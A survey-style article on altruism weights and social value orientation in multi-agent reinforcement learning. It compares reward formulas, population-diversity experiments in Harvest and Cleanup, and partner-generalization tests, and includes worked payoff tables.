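# Learned and Varied Social Value Orientations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

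## Altruism weights in the rewards of learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent gets an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many episodes it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the sum of its future rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment. Each agent's reward then depends on the others' actions, which keep changing because the others are learning too.

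The agents' interests may coincide completely, as in a team game, or conflict completely, as in Go. In a mixed-motive game, they partly coincide and partly conflict. The smallest well-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Agents that learn only from their own reward tend to end up both defecting.

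One remedy is to have each agent maximize its own reward from the environment (the extrinsic reward) plus the other agents' rewards multiplied by a number, the altruism weight. This total is the agent's effective reward. An agent with a weight of zero is selfish, and one with a negative weight gains from other agents' losses. In most early experiments, the designer gave every agent the same hand-picked weight. Researchers later let the weights differ between agents, drew them at random, evolved them, or had the agents learn them. They studied which weights serve a group well, which weights emerge when no designer picks them, and how well the agents perform with partners they have never met.

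The idea has a longer history in psychology, where social value orientation (SVO) is a person's preference for how to divide resources between themselves and others. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list the usual types: competitive people want the largest gap between their own outcome and other people's, prosocial people want the best total, and altruistic people want the best outcome for others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents such orientations, drawing on interdependence theory. According to this theory, people act on an "effective matrix" of payoffs as they value them, which can differ from the "given matrix" in the rules of the game.

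This literature represents a social value orientation as an angle between two axes, with the agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the other agents' average reward on the vertical one. An agent at 0° values only its own reward, one at 45° values both equally, and one at 90° values only the others' reward. Agents with negative angles are competitive.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Two grid worlds recur throughout the experiments. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules that most later versions adapt. Five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, and each sees only a 15-by-15 window. An agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects. It can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from another agent and 1 point from the shooter.

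In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, a new apple appears with probability 0.05 if at least three others lie within two cells, 0.02 if there are two, and 0.005 if there is one. An agent that takes the last apple in an area gets its point immediately, but the whole group loses that area for the rest of the episode. McKee and colleagues use a variant, HarvestPatch, in which the apples stand in separate patches, so stripping one patch stops regrowth only there.

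Unlike Harvest, which requires restraint, Cleanup requires agents to contribute. Apples grow in an orchard that depends on a river, and waste builds up in the river with probability 0.5 at each step. Apple growth slows as waste accumulates and stops once it covers 40% of the river. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, every episode starts at that point, so no agent gets any reward until one of them cleans. Cleaning itself gives no reward, and an agent must leave the orchard to do it.

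Both games are sequential social dilemmas, in which agents cooperate or defect through their behaviour over many steps. Hughes and colleagues test for this by comparing the payoffs of cooperating and defecting policies as the number of cooperators varies. Universal cooperation must yield a higher payoff than universal defection or cooperating among defectors. Defecting must also yield more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

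The tests can give different results for nominally the same game. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, ran a seven-agent Harvest and found that an agent gains by defecting however many of the others cooperate. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a fast re-implementation of nine such games, found fear in Harvest, but also that cooperating earns more reward than defecting when everyone else cooperates. The two groups trained their "cooperator" and "defector" policies differently, so the disagreement may come from the policies as much as from the game. Willis and colleagues also tested a mushroom-gathering game with an apparent conflict between private and group benefit. The game failed the tests, as total reward peaked with one defector present and sharing rewards slightly lowered performance.

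To score a group, researchers most often report the collective return, the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards in an episode. Hughes and colleagues add equality, which they derive from the Gini coefficient:

E = 1 − Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · ΣRᵢ)

Here R is an agent's return, N is the number of agents, and the sum in the numerator runs over every ordered pair. With five agents, the score is 1 if their returns are equal and 0.2 if one agent receives everything. The measure is meaningless when fines push the total return to zero or below. It is useful in Cleanup because agents can achieve a high collective return there with very unequal roles. In a recorded run by Willis and colleagues, one of seven agents cleaned the river full time and harvested no apples.

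### Two formulas for one orientation

Write r for an agent's own extrinsic reward, r̄ for the average of the others' rewards and θ for its orientation. Madhushani and colleagues use a weighted sum:

effective reward = r · cos θ + r̄ · sin θ

If the agent's own reward has a weight of 1, the altruism weight is tan θ, which is 0 at 0° and 1 at 45° and grows without limit towards 90°. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) write the same kind of utility as α times the agent's own reward plus β times the other's, where α and β add to 1. They remark that this linear form covers most orientations in the literature. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes, so the two notations differ only in the scale of the rewards.

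McKee and colleagues built their formula differently. Their agent has a target for how rewards should split between itself and the rest. It computes the observed reward angle, arctan(r̄/r), and pays a penalty for missing the target:

effective reward = r − w · |θ − observed reward angle|

The number w sets the strength of the penalty. In a grid world, most agents receive no reward on most steps, so McKee and colleagues smooth each agent's rewards over recent steps before the agent computes the angle. They chose w by trial, using 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup. SocialJax also uses this target-angle form.

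Both formulas are called SVO, and several researchers worked on both papers, but the formulas treat a partner's gains differently. The observed angle depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so rewards of 1 and 1 give the same 45° angle as rewards of 100 and 100. If both rewards rise from 1 to 100, a weighted sum at 45° credits the agent for the partner's 99 extra points, while the target-angle formula gives it nothing for them.

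### One prisoner's dilemma under both formulas

In the prisoner's dilemma that Madhushani and colleagues use, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Under the weighted sum, cooperating against a defector gives 5 · sin θ and defecting gives cos θ + sin θ, so cooperating is the better reply once tan θ exceeds 1/4, at about 14°. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 · cos θ + 3 · sin θ and defecting gives 5 · cos θ, so cooperating is better only once tan θ exceeds 2/3, at about 34°. Between those two angles the effective game is Chicken, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Above 34° cooperation is dominant, meaning it is the better reply to either move.

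For the target-angle form, let w be 0.1 per degree, a value chosen for this example. The observed angle is 45° after mutual cooperation or mutual defection. When one agent exploits the other, the angle is 0° for the exploiter and 90° for the exploited partner. The table gives the effective rewards under both formulas.

| Own move, partner's move | Extrinsic rewards (own, partner's) | Weighted sum at 45° | Target angle at 45° | Weighted sum at 90° | Target angle at 90° |
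|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 4.24 | 3 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 3.54 | −4.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 3.54 | 0.5 | 0 | −4 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | −3.5 |

An angle of 45° produces different games under the two formulas. Under the weighted sum, cooperation is the best reply to either move, so the dilemma disappears. Under the target angle, the best reply to cooperation is cooperation (3 against 0.5), but the best reply to defection is defection (1 against −4.5). This is a stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes, one better for both players, where a player who tries for the better one alone does badly. Two agents that have settled into mutual defection therefore have no reason to leave it.

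A larger w does not give an agent a reason to leave mutual defection. Mutual defection splits the rewards evenly, so its penalty is zero at any w, and an agent that switches to cooperating loses 1 point and incurs a penalty. When w is below about 0.044 per degree, exploiting a cooperator still earns more than cooperating with one, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 0.044 and 0.089, the game meets the strict definition of a stag hunt in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), which requires that exploiting a hunter earn at least as much as mutual safe play. At 0.1, it is a stag hunt only in the looser sense. McKee and colleagues do not give the unit of w, which greatly affects these results. If their angles were in radians, a w of 0.1 would subtract less than 0.08 points for a 45° miss, and this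 prisoner's dilemma would hardly change.

Guo and colleagues' returns for the target-angle form fit this account fairly well. Every agent in a group had the same angle. In Cleanup, the return was 0.02 at 0°, only 50.58 at 45°, 1,060.25 at 67.5° and 1,410.53 at 90°. In open Harvest, agents at 45° earned 68.28, less than the 79.71 earned by selfish agents. A group that depletes the orchard and shares the small return evenly is exactly on target at 45°. But in Coins, a two-player game in which taking the partner's coin costs the partner 2 points, 45° already gave 160.43, close to the best return of 162.46. Guo and colleagues also tuned w with every agent at 90° and kept that value for the other angles, which favours 90° in the comparison. McKee and colleagues tuned w on altruists too.

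At 90°, the best outcome for an agent under both formulas is for its partner to exploit it. Under the weighted sum, only the partner's reward counts, so the agent's effective reward peaks at 5 in this outcome. Under the target angle, this outcome scores 0 and every other outcome is negative if w is above about 0.067 per degree; below that, mutual cooperation scores higher. Two such agents cannot both get their first choice, since each needs the other to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma this is harmless, because both cooperate and collect 3. In Harvest and Cleanup, however, somebody has to eat the apples. Guo and colleagues observe that their altruists in Harvest may leave apples for one another and in extreme cases collect none, and McKee and colleagues found all-altruist populations in which a few agents took most of the reward.

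### What 45° means in a larger group

Both formulas use the average of the others' rewards, which makes angles easy to misread when there are more than two agents. In a group of seven, an agent at 45° gives each of the other six only a sixth of the weight it gives itself. A team reward, where every agent maximizes the plain sum of rewards, corresponds in the weighted-sum form to tan θ = N − 1, so θ is 45° for two agents, 76° for five and about 81° for seven.

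Willis and colleagues measured how far reward sharing can fall short of a full team reward and still produce cooperation. In reward sharing, agents pass fractions of their rewards to each other, and the fractions an agent receives act as its altruism weights. Each agent kept a share s of its own reward and split the rest equally among the others. The agents first learned selfishly, while the researchers added players one at a time. The researchers then lowered s in stages and looked for the largest s at which the group's performance was close to its best. With seven agents, this threshold was about 0.29 in Harvest and 0.25 in Cleanup, on five training runs each. In Harvest, the average collective return jumped from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. Converted to angles, the thresholds are roughly 67° and 72°. The researchers started with selfish agents to make the test hard. Agents that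 had first learned the game alone, and so had no selfish habits with others to unlearn, reached cooperation at slightly higher values of s.

A full team reward does not always produce the best return for the team. Guo and colleagues tested the same kind of sharing in Cleanup, and the return was 0 for selfish agents, 1,780 when each co-player's reward counted half as much as an agent's own, and 970 under a team reward. With seven agents, s = 0.25 implies the same ratio of one half. The usual explanation is that when everyone's apples count toward one shared reward, an agent has trouble working out which of its own actions raised it (the credit assignment problem) and can also live off the others' work. The best common weight differs between the two standard games, since in Open Harvest the team reward gave the highest return, 420.

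### Weights that the designer fixed

Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper is the direct predecessor of this work. Their agent's utility is (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's, and in their experiments α was either 0 or 0.5. They limited α to at most 0.5 so that an agent would give up some of its own payoff only when this raised the two agents' combined payoff.

Peysakhovich and Lerer studied stag hunts, where mistrust is the obstacle to cooperation. In their game, each player gets 2 for a joint hunt and 1 for foraging. If we assume that a player who hunts alone loses 4, a selfish player should hunt only if it believes its partner will hunt with probability above 5/6. At α = 0.5 the threshold drops to 5/12, because an agent that forages while its partner hunts now also bears half of the partner's loss. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove more generally that, in two-player stag hunts,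 raising either player's α widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together, and that above some value of α learning settles only on joint hunting. An agent can therefore raise its own long-run extrinsic reward by giving weight to its partner's.

In simulation, one prosocial agent in a pair helped nearly as much as two. Coordination was harder in larger groups. With five agents on a star-shaped network, making only the central one prosocial helped a great deal, but on a fully connected network a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that outside stag hunts, a partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

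Hughes and colleagues instead used inequity aversion. Their agent loses utility at rate α when others earn more than it does, and at rate β when it earns more than others. With two players and the values that worked best in their search, α = 5 and β = 0.05, the effective reward is 6r − 5r̄ for an agent that is behind and 0.95r + 0.05r̄ for one that is ahead. In the terms used here, the altruism weight depends on rank, and is strongly negative for the agent that is behind and barely positive for the one that is ahead.

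The two aversions helped in different games. In Harvest, one agent in five with an aversion to being behind was enough to make the group sustainable, because it fined the agents that over-harvested, though the fines destroyed a large amount of reward. The same aversion did not help in Cleanup. An aversion to being ahead led two of the five agents to clean steadily in that game, but only if most of the group had it, since selfish agents could exploit those that did. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the mix of types in the population is another setting that someone has to choose.

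### Two levels of adaptation

Choosing that mix is a second optimization problem on top of the first. On the inner level, the weights θ₁, …, θₙ are fixed, and each agent adapts its policy to raise its own effective reward. On the outer level, the weights vary, and a separate quantity, the outer objective, measures how good they are.

The outer objective has to differ from the effective reward, because otherwise an agent could improve its score just by changing its weight. For example, an agent whose partner is exploiting it in the prisoner's dilemma above could move from 0° to 90° under the weighted sum and raise its effective reward from 0 to 5, even if no action changed. Researchers therefore score weights by a measure whose definition does not include the weights. This may be the group's welfare, usually the collective return, or the agent's own extrinsic reward. In evolutionary work it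 is reproductive success, the number of copies an agent leaves in the next generation.

These objectives can conflict. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma has an orientation of 0° or 45° under the weighted sum, and both learn their best replies. Two selfish players earn 1 each, and two at 45° earn 3 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish player earns 5 and the other earns 0. A designer who wants the highest total will set both players to 45°, since the total is 2 with no players at 45°, 5 with one and 6 with two. A player that chooses its own weight to maximize its own extrinsic reward will pick 0° whatever its partner's orientation. The choice of orientation is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the original. In a stag hunt the conflict can disappear, which is why Peysakhovich and Lerer could recommend a prosocial weight on purely selfish grounds.

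Researchers also differ in how they set the weights. Some sample them from a distribution, then either compare distributions or train another agent with the resulting variety of partners. Others keep the weights of successful agents and mutate them. Others follow a meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the outer objective with respect to a weight, taken through the policy update that the weight influences.

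The orientation that selection favours depends heavily on how agents are paired. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) evolves the reward functions of agents in Harvest and Cleanup, and compares random matchmaking with assortative matchmaking, where similar agents play together. In the small game above, random pairing favours the selfish orientation because it earns more against either kind of partner. If agents are always paired with their own kind, agents at 45° earn 3 and selfish agents earn 1, so selection favours the 45° orientation.

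## Populations with orientations drawn from a bell curve

McKee and colleagues drew agents' orientation angles at random, kept them fixed throughout training, and compared these mixed populations with populations in which every agent had the same angle. Earlier work on mixed-motive games had mostly trained agents against copies of themselves or in fixed groups, so an agent seldom met a partner whose aims differed from its own. In purely competitive and purely cooperative games, researchers were already training agents with varied partners to make them more robust. McKee and colleagues wanted to know how such variety affects agents whose interests only partly agree.

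### Ninety-two populations per game

Each population had 30 agents. For every episode of HarvestPatch or Cleanup, the training program drew five of them at random, so an agent's group kept changing, but its partners always came from the same 29 agents. The program ran 100 episodes in parallel. All agents had the target-angle reward, with targets between 0° and 90°.

In each game, 12 populations were homogeneous, with four at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°. The other 80 were heterogeneous. McKee and colleagues drew each agent's target from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75° and one of four standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°. They trained four populations for each combination. These curves are narrow. With a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, about 95% of the agents fall between 60° and 90°, so those agents all put others well ahead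 of themselves and differ only in how far.

The table gives the results at the end of training. Each homogeneous row averages four populations and each heterogeneous row averages 16. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across populations.

| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 587.6 (101.7) | 0.90 | −9.9 (11.7) | 0.16 |
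| All at 45° | 665.9 (52.4) | 0.97 | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1552.7 (248.2) | 0.29 | 563.8 (235.2) | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 (574.6) | 0.90 | −0.1 (5.7) | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 (107.1) | 0.94 | 2.0 (2.4) | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 (236.3) | 0.95 | 6.3 (7.1) | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 (121.5) | 0.91 | 318.5 (335.0) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 (232.6) | 0.76 | 1938.5 (560.6) | 0.87 |

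The selfish populations fined each other heavily at first. They eventually stopped, but never learned to cooperate. Among the uniform populations, the altruists at 90° had the highest collective return in both games. In HarvestPatch they also beat every mixed population, with a return of 1552.7 compared with 1167.9 for the best mixed population. In Cleanup, however, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° collected more than three times as much as the uniform altruists.

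### Uniform altruists split into givers and takers

The altruists' high return in HarvestPatch went to a minority of the agents. Their equality score was 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup, while the mixed 75° populations scored 0.76 and 0.87. For comparison, a population of 30 scores 0.3 if nine agents share all the apples equally and the other 21 get none.

The reward formula explains the split. As in the prisoner's dilemma, agents with a target of 90° cannot all get their first choice, which is to receive nothing while the others receive something. If five of them share the apples equally, each observes an angle of 45° and misses its target by 45°, for a total of 225°. If one agent takes everything, the other four are exactly on target and only the taker misses, by 90°. The taker is also rewarded for its apples, because the formula includes each agent's own extrinsic reward. Identical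 altruists can therefore settle into a state in which a few take the apples and most leave them.

McKee and colleagues relate this to the "lazy agent" problem in team games, in which an agent stops doing its own task and relies on the shared reward. In the altruist populations, each specialist gets its effective reward mainly from one source, the givers by avoiding the penalty and the takers by collecting apples. Psychologists had noticed a similar difficulty in two-person games, where both players often do badly when each tries to maximize the other's outcome. If one player does this, the other does better by pursuing its own payoff.

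Specialization is harmless in a fixed group, where one agent can clean the river full time while the rest harvest. Here, however, the groups changed with every episode, and according to McKee and colleagues the specialists kept to their roles whoever their partners were. If nine of the 30 agents are takers, about one group in seven has no taker, and nearly half have two or more. In HarvestPatch, a group of givers leaves apples unpicked, and a group with several takers may strip the patches.

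Collective return is the same whoever gets the apples, so McKee and colleagues also compared the median return, which is the return of the agent in the middle when all 30 are ranked. It is low whenever most agents get little, however much the rest collect. In HarvestPatch, the median return averaged 27.8 in the heterogeneous populations and 15.8 in the homogeneous ones (p < 0.001). In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2 (p = 0.020).

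These medians pool all the angles, so they do not show how the altruists fared, but a rough calculation can give an estimate. The published collective returns match the medians in scale only if they are totals for all 30 agents rather than the five in one episode. If so, the average uniform altruist in HarvestPatch earned about 52, the average selfish agent about 20 and the average agent at 45° about 22. Returns were nearly equal within the selfish population and within the 45° population, so their medians must be close to those averages. An overall figure of 15.8 then implies a median of about 6 for the altruists, roughly a ninth of their average.

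In Cleanup, the same calculation gives the altruists a median of about 13 and an average of about 19, a much smaller gap. The homogeneous figure is low in that game mainly because the eight populations at 0° and 45° earned almost nothing. The median return therefore clearly shows the split between givers and takers in HarvestPatch, but in Cleanup it mostly reflects the failure of populations that did not care enough about others.

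### How an agent's angle shaped its behaviour

To see how agents in the mixed populations behaved, McKee and colleagues randomly picked one high-performing population for each game. Both populations had a mean target angle of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. The researchers recorded 100 episodes of each and related every agent's behaviour to its target angle. The figures below assume that the slopes are per degree, as their sizes suggest.

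In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles more often left the last apple in a patch, called an "endangered" apple, uneaten. McKee and colleagues scored this abstention from 1, for an agent that ate no endangered apples before the final step, down towards 0, for one that finished off every patch at the very start. The score rose by about 0.065 for every 10° increase in angle (p = 0.006). Agents with higher angles also kept farther from the others (p = 0.016). Distance matters because several agents harvesting together can empty one patch after another, whereas an agent alone in a patch can harvest it sustainably.

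In Cleanup, agents cleaned about 17 more units of pollution per episode for each additional 10° in their orientation angle (p = 0.001). Agents with higher angles also tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view, which kept the orchard growing. Those with lower angles were more likely to wait until few apples were left. This difference in timing remained when McKee and colleagues controlled for how often each agent went to the river.

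In both games, agents with higher target angles also observed higher reward angles, by about 1.5° per degree of target in HarvestPatch and 2.1° in Cleanup. But the observed angles stayed below the targets, so the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their orientations specified.

All of this comes from two populations chosen from the successful ones, in which nearly every agent was between 60° and 90°. The gradient is good evidence that the angle affects how agents behave within a successful group, but it doesn't show that the differences between agents made the group succeed. Madhushani and colleagues found a similar gradient over a wider range, training agents at −15°, 0°, 60°, 75° and 90° in a mushroom-gathering game. Agents at low or negative angles ate selfish and even spiteful mushrooms, while agents at high angles ate more of the prosocial kinds. Agents trained without orientations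 ate each kind in similar proportions.

### The effect of the mean and the effect of the spread

McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations produce "particularly generalized, high-performing policies" compared with uniform ones. The design makes this hard to establish, because the two kinds of population share only one mean, 45°, where the difference was small. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations had a return of 764.1 and the uniform ones 665.9. A Welch test, which compares two averages with unequal scatter, gives a p-value of about 0.15 on the published figures. In Cleanup, the returns were 6.3 for the mixed populations and 1.1 for the uniform ones. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.02, but the gap is five points across 30 agents, and both kinds of population had failed at the game. Equality in Cleanup was lower in the mixed populations, at 0.38 against 0.54.

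Except at 45°, the comparisons between mixed and uniform populations change both the mean orientation and the spread. The most successful mixed populations had a mean of 75°, but McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75° or 60°. Their result in Cleanup compares a mixed population with a mean of 75° to a uniform population at 90°, so the advantage could come from the spread, the lower mean, or both. The result is stronger because they tuned the strength of the social penalty on uniform altruists, which rules out the possibility that the altruists did worse because of a setting chosen for another population.

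The mean clearly has a large effect. The mixed populations' return in Cleanup rose from 6.3 at a mean of 45° to 1938.5 at a mean of 75°, with the same four amounts of spread at both means. A similar rise occurred without any spread between 45° and 67.5° in the uniform Cleanup groups of Guo and colleagues. But their uniform altruists, at 90°, did better still, so these runs do not show that a uniform 75° would beat a uniform 90°.

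The reward formula gives some reason to expect that lowering every agent's target from 90° to 75° would make pure givers less common, even if all agents had the same target. An agent with a 90° target hits it exactly by giving up all its apples, whereas an equal split would leave it 45° away. An agent with a 75° target misses by 15° if it gives up everything and by 30° if it splits equally. Giving up everything instead of sharing equally therefore brings the 75° agent only 15° closer to its target, compared with 45° for the 90° agent.

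Varying the agents' orientations gives some of them a reason to keep harvesting while the others hold back, so who takes the apples doesn't have to be left to chance. An agent below 67.5° is closer to its target with an equal share than with nothing, and a bell curve centred on 75° puts between 9% and 25% of agents below that angle, depending on its width.

But a spread of this size does little to make the agents' targets compatible. In a group of five, an agent with target θ meets it when its share of the total reward is 1 / (1 + 4 · tan θ), so all five can meet their targets only if these shares add up to 1. They do when every target is 45°, because each share is then a fifth. When every target is 75°, the shares add up to only 31%, and targets of 60°, 70°, 75°, 80° and 90° give the same total. Four agents at 75° and one at about 5° could all meet their targets together, but a curve centred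 on 75° practically never produces an agent at 5°.

McKee and colleagues tested the effect of spread within the 80 mixed populations by relating the median return to the mean and standard deviation of the angles. In HarvestPatch, the mean and standard deviation interacted (p = 0.030), with spread helping more where the mean was high. If the coefficient is in degrees, going from the narrowest curve to the widest changed the median return by about 8 points more at a mean of 75° than at a mean of 15°. In Cleanup, where the mixed populations had their most striking success, the interaction was not significant (p = 0.30). This is weak evidence that variety itself was responsible, because only one of the two games gave a positive result, and its p-value would double to 0.06 after a simple correction for testing both.

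The measurements also don't fully support the word "generalized". McKee and colleagues inferred generality from the median return, reasoning that agents which earn well in many different groups cannot be narrow specialists. But they scored every agent with partners from its own population, all of whom it had trained with. A high median shows that most members earn something with familiar partners, but not how they would do with strangers, which later experiments tested directly.

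### The same mean with a wider spread

The closest thing to the missing control comes from a follow-up study that shares two researchers with the original. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained populations of four agents in a six-player HarvestPatch. In one kind of population, every agent had a target of 45°. In the other, the targets were 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, which also average 45° but have a standard deviation of about 34°, three times that of the widest bell curve.

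Expected action variation measures how often two agents drawn at random from a population would choose different actions in the same situation. It was 0.30 for the uniform populations, the same as for agents with no orientation, and 0.37 for the mixed ones (p < 0.001, five training runs each). The uniform and mixed populations had the same mean orientation, so the extra variety in behaviour must come from the spread of orientations. The increase was modest compared with the effect of training eight agents instead of four, which raised the measure from 0.36 to 0.49 in HarvestPatch populations without orientations.

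McKee, Leibo and colleagues did not report how many apples the uniform and mixed populations collected. The experiment shows that a spread of orientations makes agents behave differently from one another, but not that the group benefits.

Another part of the study casts some doubt on that further step. The researchers placed single agents from populations of one, two, four or eight into HarvestPatch groups with five agents from another population. The larger populations were more varied, but their agents earned no more. Agents trained in a population of eight averaged 184, while those trained only with copies of themselves averaged 192. With five runs per population size and a standard deviation above 30, the test could have missed a moderate effect. Training in a larger population did help in Overcooked, a cooking game in which both players get the same reward, and in Capture the Flag. The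 agents in these tests had no social orientation, and their variety came from separate random starts and separate learning, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from varied orientations. It does show that varied training partners don't automatically help in a mixed-motive game.

### Who pays in an unequal group

More recent experiments use groups in which some agents care much more about others than the rest do, and show which agents end up worse off. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) placed agents on a network and let each add its neighbours' rewards to its own. The weights depend on an agent's position in the network and are not learned. In a star of five agents, the hub adds the rewards of all four others, while each outer agent adds only the hub's.

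In Cleanup, the hub became a full-time cleaner in all five training runs and collected no apples. In every network that Gao and Ventresca examined, at least one of the agents with the most connections became the main cleaner and earned the least. When they instead had agents value only the neighbours on the shortest path to the most central agent, that central agent harvested almost full time while the others cleaned for it.

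In another version, agents valued only those neighbours with whom they formed a triangle. Agents outside any triangle had no altruism weight, and they harvested without cleaning. Inside a triangle, some agents cleaned nearly full time and others mostly harvested. In a house-shaped network, the three agents of the single triangle had identical weights, and their roles changed from run to run. Uniform altruists split in a similar way, but for a different reason. Here, all three agents maximize the same sum of rewards, so it makes no difference to that objective which of them cleans.

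Results in Harvest were more mixed. In most of the five-agent networks, at least one of the best-connected agents fired the fining beam more than almost anyone else. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as a sacrifice to protect the apples its neighbours depended on. In the star, the hub learned to do this in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fined one another indiscriminately, and the collective return was the lowest of any network. The study has no comparison group with the same total weight on others' rewards spread evenly across agents, so we cannot tell from it whether an unequal distribution is better or worse for the group. The results do show how reliably the agent with the largest weights ends up making the sacrifice.

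Other mixed groups show the same thing. Hughes and colleagues trained Cleanup groups in which some agents could not clean and the others received a small signal for the group's reward. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that when four agents in a group were cooperators, the fifth earned more as a defector than it would have as a cooperator. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five different language models played Cleanup together with no altruism weights set, and the model that kept cleaning earned far less than it did in a team made up only of that model.

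The mixed 75° populations of McKee and colleagues reached an equality score of 0.87 in Cleanup, perhaps partly because their narrow bell curves left hardly any agents selfish enough to rely entirely on the others' work. A population with the same mean but made up of pure altruists and selfish agents could produce very different results, but they did not test one.

Agents can also differ in how much they are able to earn, in which case the same orientation can have different effects. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a cooperative partner, the betrayer gets five years and the partner gets three. Comparing the raw sentences makes the betrayer look like the one who lost out. Under a 45° target, an agent that can earn less than others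 may therefore defect just to close a gap that no one's behaviour caused.

Demir and colleagues scale each agent's reward to the range of rewards it has received so far, which puts the betrayer at 1 and the victim at 0. They also give agents with more influence on the environment a larger social penalty for straying from a fair outcome. They report that cooperation emerged faster with these changes in asymmetric versions of the standard games. Their agents differ in how strongly their orientation constrains them, and the designer assigns these differences by role, whereas McKee and colleagues drew the differences between their agents at random.

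## A selfish agent trained against partners of varied orientation

McKee and colleagues scored their mixed populations only with familiar partners, whereas Madhushani and colleagues tested an agent with unfamiliar ones. They first trained a few agents with different orientation angles and froze their policies, then trained one selfish agent with these as its partners. An agent that has already dealt with competitive, selfish and altruistic partners should be less likely to do badly with an unfamiliar one.

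Researchers use the term zero-shot generalization for doing well with new partners without any further learning. The policy that earns an agent the most against a given set of partners is its best response to them. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes best-response training as an "established paradigm" for agents that must work with strangers, and states the objective as

π* = arg max E[J(π, π′)]

where π′ is a partner drawn at random from the set and J is the return of policy π with that partner. In *ConventionPlay* the two players share this return, whereas Madhushani and colleagues count only the learner's own extrinsic reward. One policy has to serve for every partner, so it may earn less with any one of them than a specialist would. It can narrow the gap if it has a memory and works out during play whom it has met.

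### Frozen partners in four games

Three of the four games are two-player matrix games turned into grid worlds. Each player collects green tokens, which stand for cooperating, and red tokens, which stand for defecting. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive a payoff from the matrix below, and the share of each colour among a player's tokens counts as its probability of making that move. A player starts each round with one token of each colour, so it can never fully cooperate or fully defect. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma add five green tokens, each cooperates with probability 6/7 and earns 2.84 instead of the 3 it would earn if both cooperated fully.

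| Own move, partner's move | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An episode lasts at least 1,000 steps, long enough for dozens of rounds. Players cannot see each other's tokens, so an agent has to watch what its partner picks up or remember how earlier rounds went.

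The fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players. A red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it. A green one gives 2 points, split among all five players, and a blue one gives 3 points, split among the other four. Eating an orange one takes 0.1 points from the eater and may destroy red mushrooms. Eating green and blue mushrooms makes more of them grow, but the eater cannot move while digesting them. The game resembles Chicken. A selfish player does best by eating red mushrooms while the others eat green and blue, but if everyone eats red, the supply runs out.

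For each matrix game, Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents together, with orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° under the weighted sum. In the mushroom game they added a fifth at 90°. Each agent spent about half its episodes with copies of itself and half with the others. For comparison, they trained equally large sets of agents with no orientation. They then froze each set and trained a selfish learner against it, and repeated the procedure three times.

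The orientations changed how the partners played. In each matrix game, the agents without orientations collected similar mixes of the two colours. Among the oriented agents, those with higher angles collected a larger share of green.

### Strangers from Melting Pot

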